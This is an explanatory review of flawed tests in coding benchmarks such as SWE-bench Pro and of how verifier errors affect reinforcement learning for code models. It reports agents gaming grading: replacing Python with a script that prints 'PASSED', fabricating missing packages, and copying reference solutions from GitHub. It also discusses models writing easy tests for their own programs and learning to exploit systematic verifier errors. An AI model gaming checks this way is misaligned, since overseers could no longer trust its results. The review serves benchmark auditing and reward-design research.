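A passing program shows that the instruction is sufficient for at least one competent engineer. It does not show that every correct solution would pass, and it gives no evidence about whether wrong solutions would fail. It is also somewhat unclear how many edits were checked this way. According to the paper's abstract, a second engineer verified every revised instruction. But the paper describes the check as part of the engineers' work on flagged tasks, and another 116 instructions were then edited in a final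 review of the whole set.

The repaired instruction for the vuls task calls for removing `.app`. After the repair, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved the task, which no agent had solved before.

### What the repair changed

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, so the repair touched 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). The remaining 251 changed only through improvements to the shared grading software, and the released set has 642 tasks. Each task counts once in this table, under the fault that its main edit addressed:

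| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little, or only incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | **391** | **89** |

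More than half of the repairs concern grading software, so the 66% is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. Many of those repairs only changed a script to run the few tests a task needed instead of the whole project's tests. The first four rows, which cover faults in the instructions and tests themselves, add up to 212 tasks, or 29% of the set. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the faulty tasks may differ between the two audits.

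The grading faults could still be serious. In one task, every correct patch had to update a configuration file that the hidden test patch also changed. The old software could not apply the test patch on top of the agent's edit, so it recorded a failure. Conflicts like this had caused a total of 44 failed runs for Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

Unstated requirements are the largest group after the grading faults, at 141 tasks, even though the original set had a requirements list written to prevent them. Most repairs briefly state an exact value, an order or a function's signature. Dan and colleagues discarded a task if its test depended on how the reference solution was written, because including those details in the task would reveal the answer.

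Dan and colleagues discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests, because the engineers did not write new tests. The remaining task gained one extra check. One discarded task, from the software tool flipt, required a new cache, but its tests covered only how the cache handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

Discarding these tasks was a cautious choice, but Dan and colleagues probably missed others like them. OpenAI's engineers had named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the original set, or about 69 tasks, twice as many as Dan and colleagues found. Rajan's attacks, which got wrong patches past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks, also suggest that they missed some. Their final checks could not have caught tests that accept non-empty wrong patches, because they confirmed only that the reference solution passes every task and that an empty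 patch fails every task.

### Grading in a clean container

The original software ran the tests in the sandbox where the agent had worked. It restored the test files but not the installed programs, so an agent could replace Python with a script that printed "PASSED" and receive full marks without editing any source code. V2 saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there.

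After Dan and colleagues cut off network access, some agents that could not download a software package fabricated one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling did it too. The tests passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed in the fresh copy of the project, which lacked the forged files. A forgery inside the patch would carry over to the fresh copy, so Dan and colleagues search the patches for forgeries separately.

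They had cut off the network because a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Repairing the instructions and tests would not have corrected the scores, because the copied solutions were correct.

### Changing the description or changing the test

Another team repaired the same set of 731 tasks at about the same time but made different choices. To build SWE-bench Pro Verified, the team started from problems that users and outside auditors had reported. According to Aggarwal and Hu, it collected 119 tasks with reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow.

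Dan and colleagues present their method as the better of the two. They audited all 731 tasks, while the other team started with the reported ones. To validate edits, they had a person write a program blind instead of using trial runs by models, as the other team did. They let an agent contact only the server that runs the model, whereas the other team blocks a list of websites. They also stress that they never change a hidden test to match an instruction, which implies that the other team sometimes does.

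Each kind of repair has a drawback. Loosening a test lets correct alternatives pass, but it may also let wrong patches through, as the Pylint path shows. Adding a requirement to the description keeps the test as strict as before and gives the model an arbitrary detail it would otherwise have to guess. But a longer list of requirements leaves less for the model to work out and moves the task further from the short issue a real user wrote. Zhang and colleagues also chose to add requirements when they built SWE-Gym-Verified, an audited training set.

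A trial run by a model is cheaper than a blind attempt by an engineer, and it can be repeated. On public projects, though, it is weaker evidence that the instruction is complete, because a model that remembers the original fix may supply a missing detail from memory, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`.

### Why stronger models expose the faults

When models failed most tasks, a faulty test was easy to mistake for a hard problem. Suppose that 16% of tasks have tests that reject every reasonable fix and the rest are sound. If a model solves 20% of the sound tasks, faulty tests account for about a fifth of its failures. If it solves 90% of them, faulty tests account for about two thirds, because it fails far fewer sound tasks.

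Aggarwal and Hu also found that flagged tasks were concentrated among the unsolved ones. Their judges flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the 30 leading systems had solved, compared with 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved. This pattern alone does not prove that the tests are at fault, since vague issues are also harder to solve. But even at the same estimated difficulty, systems solved flagged tasks much less often than unflagged ones.

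A strong model also supplies a plausible alternative fix, which the 2024 reviewers lacked. To notice that a test is too narrow, a reviewer has to imagine a correct patch that would fail it, which is difficult with the developers' patch at hand and only an hour to spend. An agent that has not seen the developers' patch writes its own, and the test log shows exactly where the two differ. Dan and colleagues used this method to find the 39 tasks that a comparison of the documents had missed.

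Reading the tasks more carefully also helps. Without running any code, Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 117 tasks that three developers had each let through. The judges had to list every requirement in the tests and, for each one the issue didn't specify, describe a reasonable fix that would violate it. The developers in 2024 only had to give an overall label.

Examining failures can reveal tests that reject good patches, but it misses tests that accept bad ones, because those results look like successes. OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could not measure how many wrong fixes the benchmark accepts. As models improve, auditors who study only failures will find fewer faults, even if the tests are no better at rejecting wrong code.

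### The auditors' interests

OpenAI had helped to create SWE-bench Verified, so its criticism in February counted against its own work. In July, however, OpenAI stood to gain if people stopped trusting SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reports that Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on that benchmark, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. That does not make OpenAI's audit wrong, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

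Scale AI was repairing its own product after public criticism, and Jeff Da is a lead author of both the original paper and the V2 paper. The failure audit examined attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so a task that unfairly rejected their patches had a better chance of being repaired or removed than one that rejected only another model's. Opus 5 came first on the repaired set, with 99.4%. This advantage cannot have been decisive, since the strongest version of GPT-5.6 scored 95.5%, behind Kimi K3, which took no part in the audit. But the advantage does weaken Dan and colleagues' argument that the leading models' success on all 642 tasks independently confirms that each one is solvable.

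Outsiders can check only some of these claims. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published the conclusions of both audits but not its labels for individual tasks, so nobody else can see which 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified it considers faulty or check whether other engineers would agree. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with the audit results and the tests' hidden requirements. Dan and colleagues released the V2 tasks, the grading scripts and the grade for every run, which lets others look for remaining faults.

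## Can models write and check the tests?

Engineers spent hundreds of hours repairing SWE-bench Pro, even though they wrote almost no new tests. That pace is too slow for training sets with tens of thousands of tasks, so developers increasingly have language models write tests or check existing ones.

A developer who has a trusted reference solution can at least check that a new test accepts one correct program. Without a reference, a failed test could mean that either the test or the program is wrong. For example, if a model writes a test that expects `second_largest([5, 5, 1])` to be 5 and a program returns 1, running them cannot show which is wrong. The test is often at fault. In Rajan's audit, most of the model-written repair tests with a clear result rejected the developers' own fix.

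### Many tests as votes

Even if single tests are unreliable, a large number of them may identify the right program. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this on HumanEval+ in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*. For each question, one model wrote 200 programs and another wrote 100 tests. Each program got one vote for every test it passed, and the program with the most votes became the answer. The researchers then checked that answer against the benchmark's own tests.

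More tests led to better choices. With GPT-4o as the test writer, adding tests gained about 11 points for programs by Llama3-8B and 5 points for those by the larger Llama3-70B. The gains were larger on harder problems. Writing more tests also partly made up for lower quality. Tests by Gemma-2-27B were much worse than tests by Llama3.1-70B when each model wrote one, but about as good when each wrote 100.

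Ma and colleagues trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write large numbers of tests with less compute. They had Llama3.1-70B write tests for problems with known solutions and ran each test on the solution. If a test failed, they sent it back with the error message for repair. They then dropped tests that accepted wrong programs written by a weaker model and trained CodeRM-8B to imitate the rest. This table shows the share of problems solved with a single program and with the program selected using CodeRM-8B's tests. LiveCodeBench is a set of recent contest problems.

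| Benchmark | Llama3-8B, single program | Selected by CodeRM | GPT-4o-mini, single program | Selected by CodeRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 53.6% | 72.0% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| MBPP+ | 49.2% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 75.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 12.0% | 15.2% | 34.8% | 39.2% |

On HumanEval+, CodeRM's tests selected among Llama3-8B's programs as well as tests written by the 70-billion-parameter model that had taught CodeRM. The small gain for Llama3-8B on LiveCodeBench isn't very surprising, because voting can't help on a problem where every candidate program is wrong.

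Voting relies on the tests having different errors. Suppose that 20 of 100 tests for `second_largest` contain repeated numbers, and that 14 of those have the wrong expected output because the model misread the task. A program that keeps duplicates passes the 80 ordinary tests and those 14, for 94 votes, while the correct program gets 86. With 1,000 tests in the same proportions, the wrong program wins by 940 to 860, so adding tests makes the wrong choice more certain. The risk is greatest when the same model writes the programs and the tests, since a misreading of the task can then affect both.

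Generating more programs has a limit too. Suppose that 5% of a model's programs are correct, that the tests accept all of these and 10% of the wrong ones, and that a developer keeps the first program to pass. With ten attempts, at least one program passes 79% of the time. But only 34% of passing programs are correct, so the developer gets a correct one 27% of the time. Unlimited attempts would raise this only to 34%, because wrong programs would keep passing at the same rate.

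Voting can give worse results when there are more programs to choose from. This happened in one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, in which Llama3.1-70B wrote the tests and Llama3-70B wrote the programs. The researchers suggest that a large enough sample includes wrong programs that happen to do well on the tests. The two models are also closely related, so shared errors may have contributed.

### When voting works

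Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, give a condition under which voting becomes reliable. It uses two rates. The soundness error, α, is the probability that a generated test rejects the reference solution. The counterexample rate, δ, is the probability that a test accepts the reference solution and rejects a given wrong program; the calculation uses the wrong program that is hardest to catch. For *N* programs, at least one of them correct, and *K* independent tests with legal inputs:

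```
P(wrong choice) ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−K (δ − α)² / 2)
```

If δ is larger than α, each test favors the correct program on average, and that program's lead grows with the number of tests. In the `second_largest` example, α is 0.14 and δ is 0.06, so the formula offers no guarantee for any number of tests.

The guarantee is weak when there are few tests. With 16 programs and a margin of 0.3 between the two rates, it takes 127 tests to bring the bound below 5%. Xu and colleagues mostly use one test per program. With 16 of each, the bound is above 1, and therefore meaningless, unless the margin exceeds 0.58. The formula is more useful as a guide to training a test writer, which should first make fewer wrong tests and then catch more wrong programs.

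### Training a model to write tests

Xu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train one model to write both programs and tests. The reward for programs comes from the data set's own tests, as usual. Recent programs go into a pool, and the model then receives a problem with one program from the pool and writes a test for it.

In the first stage, the test earns a reward of 1 if the reference solution gives the expected output and the test is not a copy of an example in the problem statement. This teaches the model to write correct tests, but a trivial test like `second_largest([3, 1, 2]) == 2` also earns full reward. The second stage begins once about 75% of the tests earn full reward. The pool then holds only wrong programs, and a test must also make its particular program fail. The program can fail by giving a wrong answer, crashing or running out of time.

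The order matters because a weak model almost never writes a test that meets the second standard. When Xu and colleagues used the stricter reward from the start, a 1.5-billion-parameter model received almost no reward for long periods and so had little to learn from. Stopping after the first stage also gave weaker results. For a 7-billion-parameter model on TACO, adding the model's own tests to one existing test per problem raised the score by 0.9 points after the first stage alone and by 3.1 points after both stages.

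To separate the effects of the two skills, the researchers also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each one alone. "Selected" means that a program was chosen using the model's own tests, from 16 candidates on TACO and 32 on LiveCodeBench.

| Training | TACO, single program | TACO, selected | LiveCodeBench, single program | LiveCodeBench, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 5.8% | 14.4% | 22.0% |
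| Programs only | 11.2% | 11.9% | 18.5% | 21.1% |
| Tests only | 7.9% | 15.4% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Both | 12.3% | 20.5% | 20.6% | 27.5% |

A model that learns to write better programs doesn't automatically write better tests. On TACO, selection added less than a point after training on programs alone, compared with more than 8 points after training on both programs and tests. Training the model to write tests also slightly improved its programs.

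The model's tests helped more when combined with human-written tests than when they replaced them. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's own tests raised its LiveCodeBench score from 28.6% to 43.0%. The public examples in the problem statements, fewer than three per problem, raised it to 46.0% alone. After training, the score was 48.8% with the model's tests alone and 54.8% with the public examples added.

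Xu and colleagues also had CodeRM-8B write tests for the trained model's programs. On TACO, programs chosen using these tests were correct slightly less often than programs picked at random (23.7% against 24.1%), while the trained model's own tests reached 35.4%. CodeRM-8B started from a weaker model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning versus imitation. Quadrupling the number of the trained model's own tests added only 1.1 points on TACO and 1.7 on LiveCodeBench. Some problems have no correct program to choose, which limits the possible gain, but the new tests may also have tended to miss the same errors as the old ones.

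The method needs a reference solution for every training problem, which excludes most problems. Xu and colleagues could use only 6,318 of TACO's 25,433 problems, because they required at least 50 tests and a known solution that passed them all. They showed that a model can learn to write much better tests, but they never used the generated tests to reward programs, so their results don't show whether those tests would be a safe reward.

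If one model wrote both the programs and the tests that reward them, it could get more reward by writing easy tests. *Code-A1* (2026) addresses this kind of collusion by using one model to write programs and rewarding a second model when its tests make those programs fail. The second model has no incentive to write easy tests, but incorrect tests also make programs fail, so something still has to check that the tests are correct.

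*CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a reward based on branch coverage to train a test writer with only 0.6 billion parameters. The model earns this reward only if its test runs without crashing and expects the right output; otherwise it loses points. When the reward was proportional to coverage, the model mostly tested ordinary cases, so the team made the reward rise slowly at first and steeply near full coverage. This should encourage tests of unusual branches, but the reward gives no extra credit for exposing a wrong program.

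### Agreement in place of a reference solution

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, instead judge tests by how a varied set of programs behaves on them. They started with 75,084 problems from five public collections and removed near-duplicates, which left 30,437. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each problem into a harder one and wrote about 20 tests for it. Eight open models then each wrote eight programs per problem, 64 in total.

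Three rounds of refinement followed, in which a prompted model wrote more tests using two methods:

- It received the two programs that passed the most tests and three whose results differed most from each other, and wrote tests for cases that the existing ones missed.
- It received five programs with nearly identical results and wrote tests that at least one of them had to pass and at least one had to fail.

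After each round, Ruan and colleagues discarded tests that fewer than 10% of the programs passed, reasoning that such tests were probably wrong. They also kept at most five tests for each pattern of passes and failures. *ACE* (2026) uses a milder version of the first rule, dropping only tests that every program fails.

The 10% rule, which requires at least 7 of the 64 programs to pass a test, can remove good tests and keep wrong ones. If only three programs solve a problem, the rule removes any test that fails all the others, even though such a test would be useful for training. It also keeps a wrong test based on a common misreading of the problem, because many programs share the misreading and pass. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the tests are correct.

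The average number of tests per problem rose from 10.8 to 35.0, and pass@1 for the 64 programs fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. Pass@1 could have fallen because sound tests caught more errors or because faulty tests rejected correct programs. Ruan and colleagues concede that the drop doesn't prove the tests improved, and point to the training results as further evidence. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the data from each round. Its average score on a group of coding benchmarks was 44.8 before training, 46.6 with the initial tests, and 47.2, 48.5 and 49.0 after successive rounds of refinement.

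More than half of the total 4.2-point gain came after the initial version. The set of problems also grew from 18,803 to 21,642, so the tests may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the steady rise makes it unlikely that refinement mainly added faulty tests. Another option is to accept that some tests will be wrong and adjust the reward accordingly, as *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) proposes.

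### Scoring code without running it

A model can also judge a program by reading it, so grading requires neither a sandbox nor tests. This is attractive for repository tasks, where tests are hard to write and slow to run. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read the full record of an agent's attempt and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the attempt resolved the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A model limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of these records, so SWE-RM accepts up to 256,000 tokens.

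Shum and colleagues first used SWE-RM, which judges an attempt by reading it, to choose among 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. This raised the score of the agent model Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. On these tasks from real projects, SWE-RM chose better than two methods that run model-written tests. Those methods reached 52.6% and 54.6% with Flash, and 65.0% and 67.6% with Max, so one of them did worse with Max than a single attempt.

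A scorer that is good at picking the best of several attempts can still be a bad reward for training. Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training with one went smoothly, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, while reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt.

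Two other measures did distinguish the scorers. One is the probability that a successful attempt scores higher than an unsuccessful one, which was 0.76 for the better scorer and 0.67 for the worse. The other is calibration, which is how closely scores match actual success rates. For example, about 90% of the attempts that receive 0.9 should have succeeded. The average mismatch was 0.08 for the better scorer and 0.21 for the worse.

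The main training experiment combined SWE-RM's score with the test result. A passing patch received a reward of 1 plus its score, a failing patch received only its score, and an unfinished attempt received its score minus 0.5. This combination reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Training with the score alone brought quick progress at first but weaker results later. On four other benchmarks, training with the score alone and training with tests alone gave results within 1.3 points of each other. That similarity is the strongest evidence here that a model can replace running tests during training.

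But the scorer itself learned from test results. Shum and colleagues labeled each training example by whether the patch passed its fail-to-pass tests, so a wrong patch that passed counted as a success. The scorer may average out isolated labeling errors, such as those caused by a test that requires a name no one could guess. If weak tests repeatedly accept the same kind of wrong patch, though, it will probably learn to score such patches highly. SWE-bench Verified grades the trained model with tests from the same kind of source, so it may not reveal this bias.

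The combined reward also cannot overturn a wrong test result. Suppose two patches pass, a correct one with a score of 0.9 and a wrong one with 0.2, and two fail, a correct one with 0.8 and a wrong one with 0.1. With one point added for passing, their rewards are 1.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, with a mean of 1.0. Training still reinforces the wrong patch that passed and discourages the correct one that failed, even though the scorer is right about all four.

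Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, measured how well models can judge contest programs by reading them. They showed a model two to five programs and asked it to pick the only one that passed every test. Guessing would succeed about 32% of the time. The programs came from problems in CodeContests+ whose tests had accepted more than 90% of correct submissions and rejected more than 90% of wrong ones. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding each right choice.

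The best model, with 14 billion parameters, chose correctly 88.0% of the time when the wrong programs failed at least half of the tests. It did almost as well, at 83.7%, when stronger models had written the programs. When the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests, its accuracy fell to 66.8%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 40.7% on these near misses, not far above guessing. The larger model needed long reasoning to reach 66.8%. With a training limit of 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384, its accuracy on near misses was only 54.6%.

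Wrong programs that are almost correct matter most for reward, because weak tests are likely to accept them. The experiment leaves out the hardest of these, since a wrong program that passed every test would have counted as correct. Picking the right program when told there is exactly one is also easier than judging a single program, which a reward requires. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not train a code generator with their models because they thought it would take too many resources for so many comparisons.

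### Checking that tests match the task

Models can also vet tests that people wrote. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that the Qwen team built to judge repository tasks. The agent reads the instruction and the tests, explores the project and runs commands in it. It then judges whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instruction requires. Each answer is decided by a vote across several runs.

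The Qwen team compared these answers with human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's "yes" answers that people agreed with, and recall is the share of people's "yes" labels that the judge matched.

| Judge | Clear instruction: precision | Recall | Tests match: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 97.3% | 92.2% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 95.5% | 92.2% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
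| Qwen-Max with examples | 100.0% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max with examples and the reference fix | 100.0% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 87.2% |

The judge recognized clear instructions reliably but was less reliable at judging whether the tests matched. Even in the last row, when it decided that the tests matched, people disagreed about a quarter of the time. The recall figures are consistent with a sample of only 77 clear instructions and 47 matching test suites, so differences of a few points between the rows mean little.

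Showing the judge the reference fix helped it recognize more of the sound tests, but its precision fell slightly. The drop may be chance, though it would also fit what happened with SWE-bench Pro, where people who knew the solution failed to notice that the instructions left out details.

The Qwen team then used the judge to filter the training data for an internal version of Qwen-Turbo. Compared with unfiltered data, reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. The gain may come partly from removing tasks whose tests give wrong rewards. The filter also tends to remove tasks that no attempt solves, since the judge rated many more of these as faulty, so training may also have improved because it spent more time on tasks the model could learn from.

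## What should errors in the reward do to training?

Test suites written by people and by models have all contained errors. How these errors affect training depends on whether they are random. If they are, a short calculation predicts that training still moves toward correct programs, but more slowly. If the tests accept the same kind of wrong program every time, the model being trained can learn to write that kind.

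### From error rates to advantages

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculated how a faulty verifier affects GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at one task. Their result depends mainly on Youden's index, J, which is the verifier's acceptance rate for correct programs minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts programs at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong programs more often than correct ones.

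Suppose that a share *p* of the model's programs for a task are wrong. The verifier accepts correct programs with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. An accepted program earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, so the average reward is

```
q = (1 − p)·a + p·b
```

Because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is

```
σ = √( q·(1 − q) )
```

GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Correct programs earn *a* on average and wrong ones earn *b*, so their average advantages are (a − q)/σ and (b − q)/σ. In the difference between the two, *q* cancels:

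```
gap = (a − b) / σ = J / σ
```

The gap shows how strongly an update favors correct programs over wrong ones. Here it is for a task on which 70% of the model's programs are wrong:

| | Perfect verifier | Faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct programs | 100% | 95% |
| Accepts wrong programs | 0% | 30% |
| J | 1 | 0.65 |
| Average reward | 0.30 | 0.495 |
| Standard deviation | 0.46 | 0.50 |
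| Average advantage of a correct program | +1.53 | +0.91 |
| Average advantage of a wrong program | −0.65 | −0.39 |
| Gap | 2.18 | 1.30 |

The faulty verifier still favors correct programs, but only about 60% as strongly. (The formula assumes a large group of attempts. In a group of eight, the mean and standard deviation vary by chance.)

The same error rates do more damage on hard tasks. With the error rates of CodeContests+ on problems with a single right output, the gap is 82% of what a perfect verifier would give if half of a model's programs are correct, but only 46% if 5% are correct. The strengthened tests of CodeContests++ would raise that 46% to 73%, assuming that their error rates are the same for a model's programs as for people's.

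### Slower, stopped or reversed

In the simplest case, a task has one kind of correct program and one kind of wrong program. Rad and colleagues show that the share of wrong programs then changes at the rate

```
dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²·(1 − p)²
```

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong programs become rarer. If J is zero, the reward gives no direction. If J is negative, wrong programs take over. As long as J is positive, the equation leads to the same end as with a perfect verifier, only later. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate".

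This prediction requires the model to write a correct program at least occasionally, because if *p* is 1, the right-hand side is zero and nothing changes. The prediction also assumes that training has no penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model. The original GRPO objective includes such a penalty, and Rad and colleagues show that the model then settles at a balance point. A weaker reward signal leaves more wrong programs at that point, and longer training does not remove them.

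The equation also applies to each task separately, so a data set with a high average J can still contain tasks where J is negative. For example, if the only `second_largest` test with repeated numbers expects `[5, 5, 1]` to give 5, it rejects every correct program and accepts incorrect ones that keep duplicates.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight attempts per problem. They treated the original test results as correct, flipped some of them at random before computing the rewards, and trained without the drift penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems. The table shows its accuracy on those problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs per setting.

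| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive and barely changed when J was zero. When J was only slightly negative, the model lost almost all its ability, which is a surprisingly large drop. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes longer answers, which exceed the length limit and receive zero reward even when they were heading toward a correct solution. These extra false negatives would lower J further.

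The experiment supports the prediction about which direction training would move better than the prediction about where it would end up. All the runs with a positive J below 1 ended below the clean run, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where the curves would have ended with more training.

The two settings with a J of 0.3 also gave different results, with false positives doing more harm than false negatives. The formulas Rad and colleagues give for late training imply the opposite, although they present this result as support for them. In those formulas, the share of wrong programs eventually falls as the inverse square of training time without false negatives, but only as the inverse of training time with them. The run with only false positives should therefore eventually have the smaller share of wrong programs.

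The gap at the start of training explains the result better. With 12.8% of programs correct, J/σ is 1.56 for the run with only false negatives and 0.68 for the run with only false positives. When most programs are wrong, false positives cause so many of them to be rewarded that a correct program hardly stands out. In groups of eight, the values are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60, because false negatives leave many groups without any rewarded program. The run with only false negatives, which did better, still has the higher value.

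### When the same wrong program always passes

The derivation assumes that every wrong program has the same chance of passing. A real test suite normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same program, so some wrong programs always pass and others always fail.

The eight attempts at `second_largest` show how J can change during training. Three are correct, one wrongly keeps duplicates but passes, and four are wrong and fail. The tests accept every correct program and one of the five wrong ones, so J is 0.8, but all four passing programs get the same reward. Training removes the four that fail. If the remaining programs keep their ratio of three to one, the model ends up writing a wrong program a quarter of the time, and every program passes. The tests then accept every wrong program the model still writes, so J falls to 0 even though the tests haven't changed.

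On a harder task, the group might contain one correct program, three that keep duplicates and four that fail. J is still positive, at 0.57. If the one-to-three ratio among accepted programs stays the same, the share of correct programs rises from one in eight to one in four and stops there. But in Rad and colleagues' equations, when several kinds of program earn the same reward, the kind that is most common at the start gradually displaces the others. They discuss this as a loss of variety among correct solutions, but the mathematics is the same if one of the rewarded programs is wrong. The program that keeps duplicates could therefore displace the correct one even while J is positive.

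*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error depends only on whether the answer is correct, so its rate stays constant during training. A systematic error also depends on the task or on what the model wrote, so its rate can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid it. For example, a missing test for repeated numbers causes a systematic error, while a test that occasionally fails because the computer is busy is closer to a random one.

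### How much random error can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied random errors in more detail in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They used 374 training problems from MBPP, the set of short Python exercises, with three tests per problem. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the reward for an attempt was the share of tests it passed. Each problem therefore produced a grid of 48 verdicts, with a row for each attempt and a column for each test.

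Plesner and colleagues flipped an average of 10% of the verdicts in four patterns. They measured the share of tests passed on 90 other problems, without flipping any verdicts. The table shows the best score during training. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All 48 verdicts for a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
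| One test's verdicts on all 16 attempts | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| One attempt's verdicts on all three tests | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each verdict separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The error rate was the same in all four patterns, but flips that affected the whole group lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while flips that affected single attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

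Plesner and colleagues explain why flipping the whole grid does little harm. It replaces each reward *r* with 1 − *r*, which exactly reverses every advantage. If this happens 10% of the time, 90% of the updates point the right way and 10% point the opposite way, leaving 80% of the signal on average. Flipping single attempts changes how the attempts in a group rank against each other, which matters most once the model solves a problem reliably. If all 16 attempts are correct, flipping the whole grid gives them all zero, so the group has no effect. If each attempt is flipped independently with 10% probability, at least one is flipped in 81% of such groups, and the update then discourages correct programs at random.

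The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on the mildest error pattern, whole-grid flips. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with increasing rates of these flips, using three to six runs per setting, and averaged two evaluations late in training. The score was 0.890 without errors and stayed within 0.01 of that up to a rate of 20%. It fell to 0.870 at 30%, 0.806 at 40% and 0.355 at 50%. With so few runs, the true effect at 20% could be anywhere from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

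Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to writing correct code. Early in training, answers often ran out of space before the model finished them. An answer without a code block always received −0.25, regardless of noise in the test verdicts, so even the noisiest reward taught the model to finish. With half of all grids flipped, the best score still averaged 0.599, 11 points above the untrained model.

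In other experiments, the effect of random errors depended on the model and the training setup as well as the error rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors, reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a set of math problems when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study in the survey, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a drift penalty and left out GRPO's usual limit on update size, and restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points.

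All these experiments drew the errors at random, so a model couldn't learn which programs would benefit. Plesner and colleagues also tested errors that a model could learn to predict, by replacing the test runs with a language model that read each program and judged whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of the programs that passed, but the smaller one was more often wrong when it predicted a pass. Each judge was used in only one run and judged different programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

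### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with an algorithm similar to GRPO. With a perfect verifier, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added one error pattern at a time to the verifier and tracked both the faulty reward and the true one.

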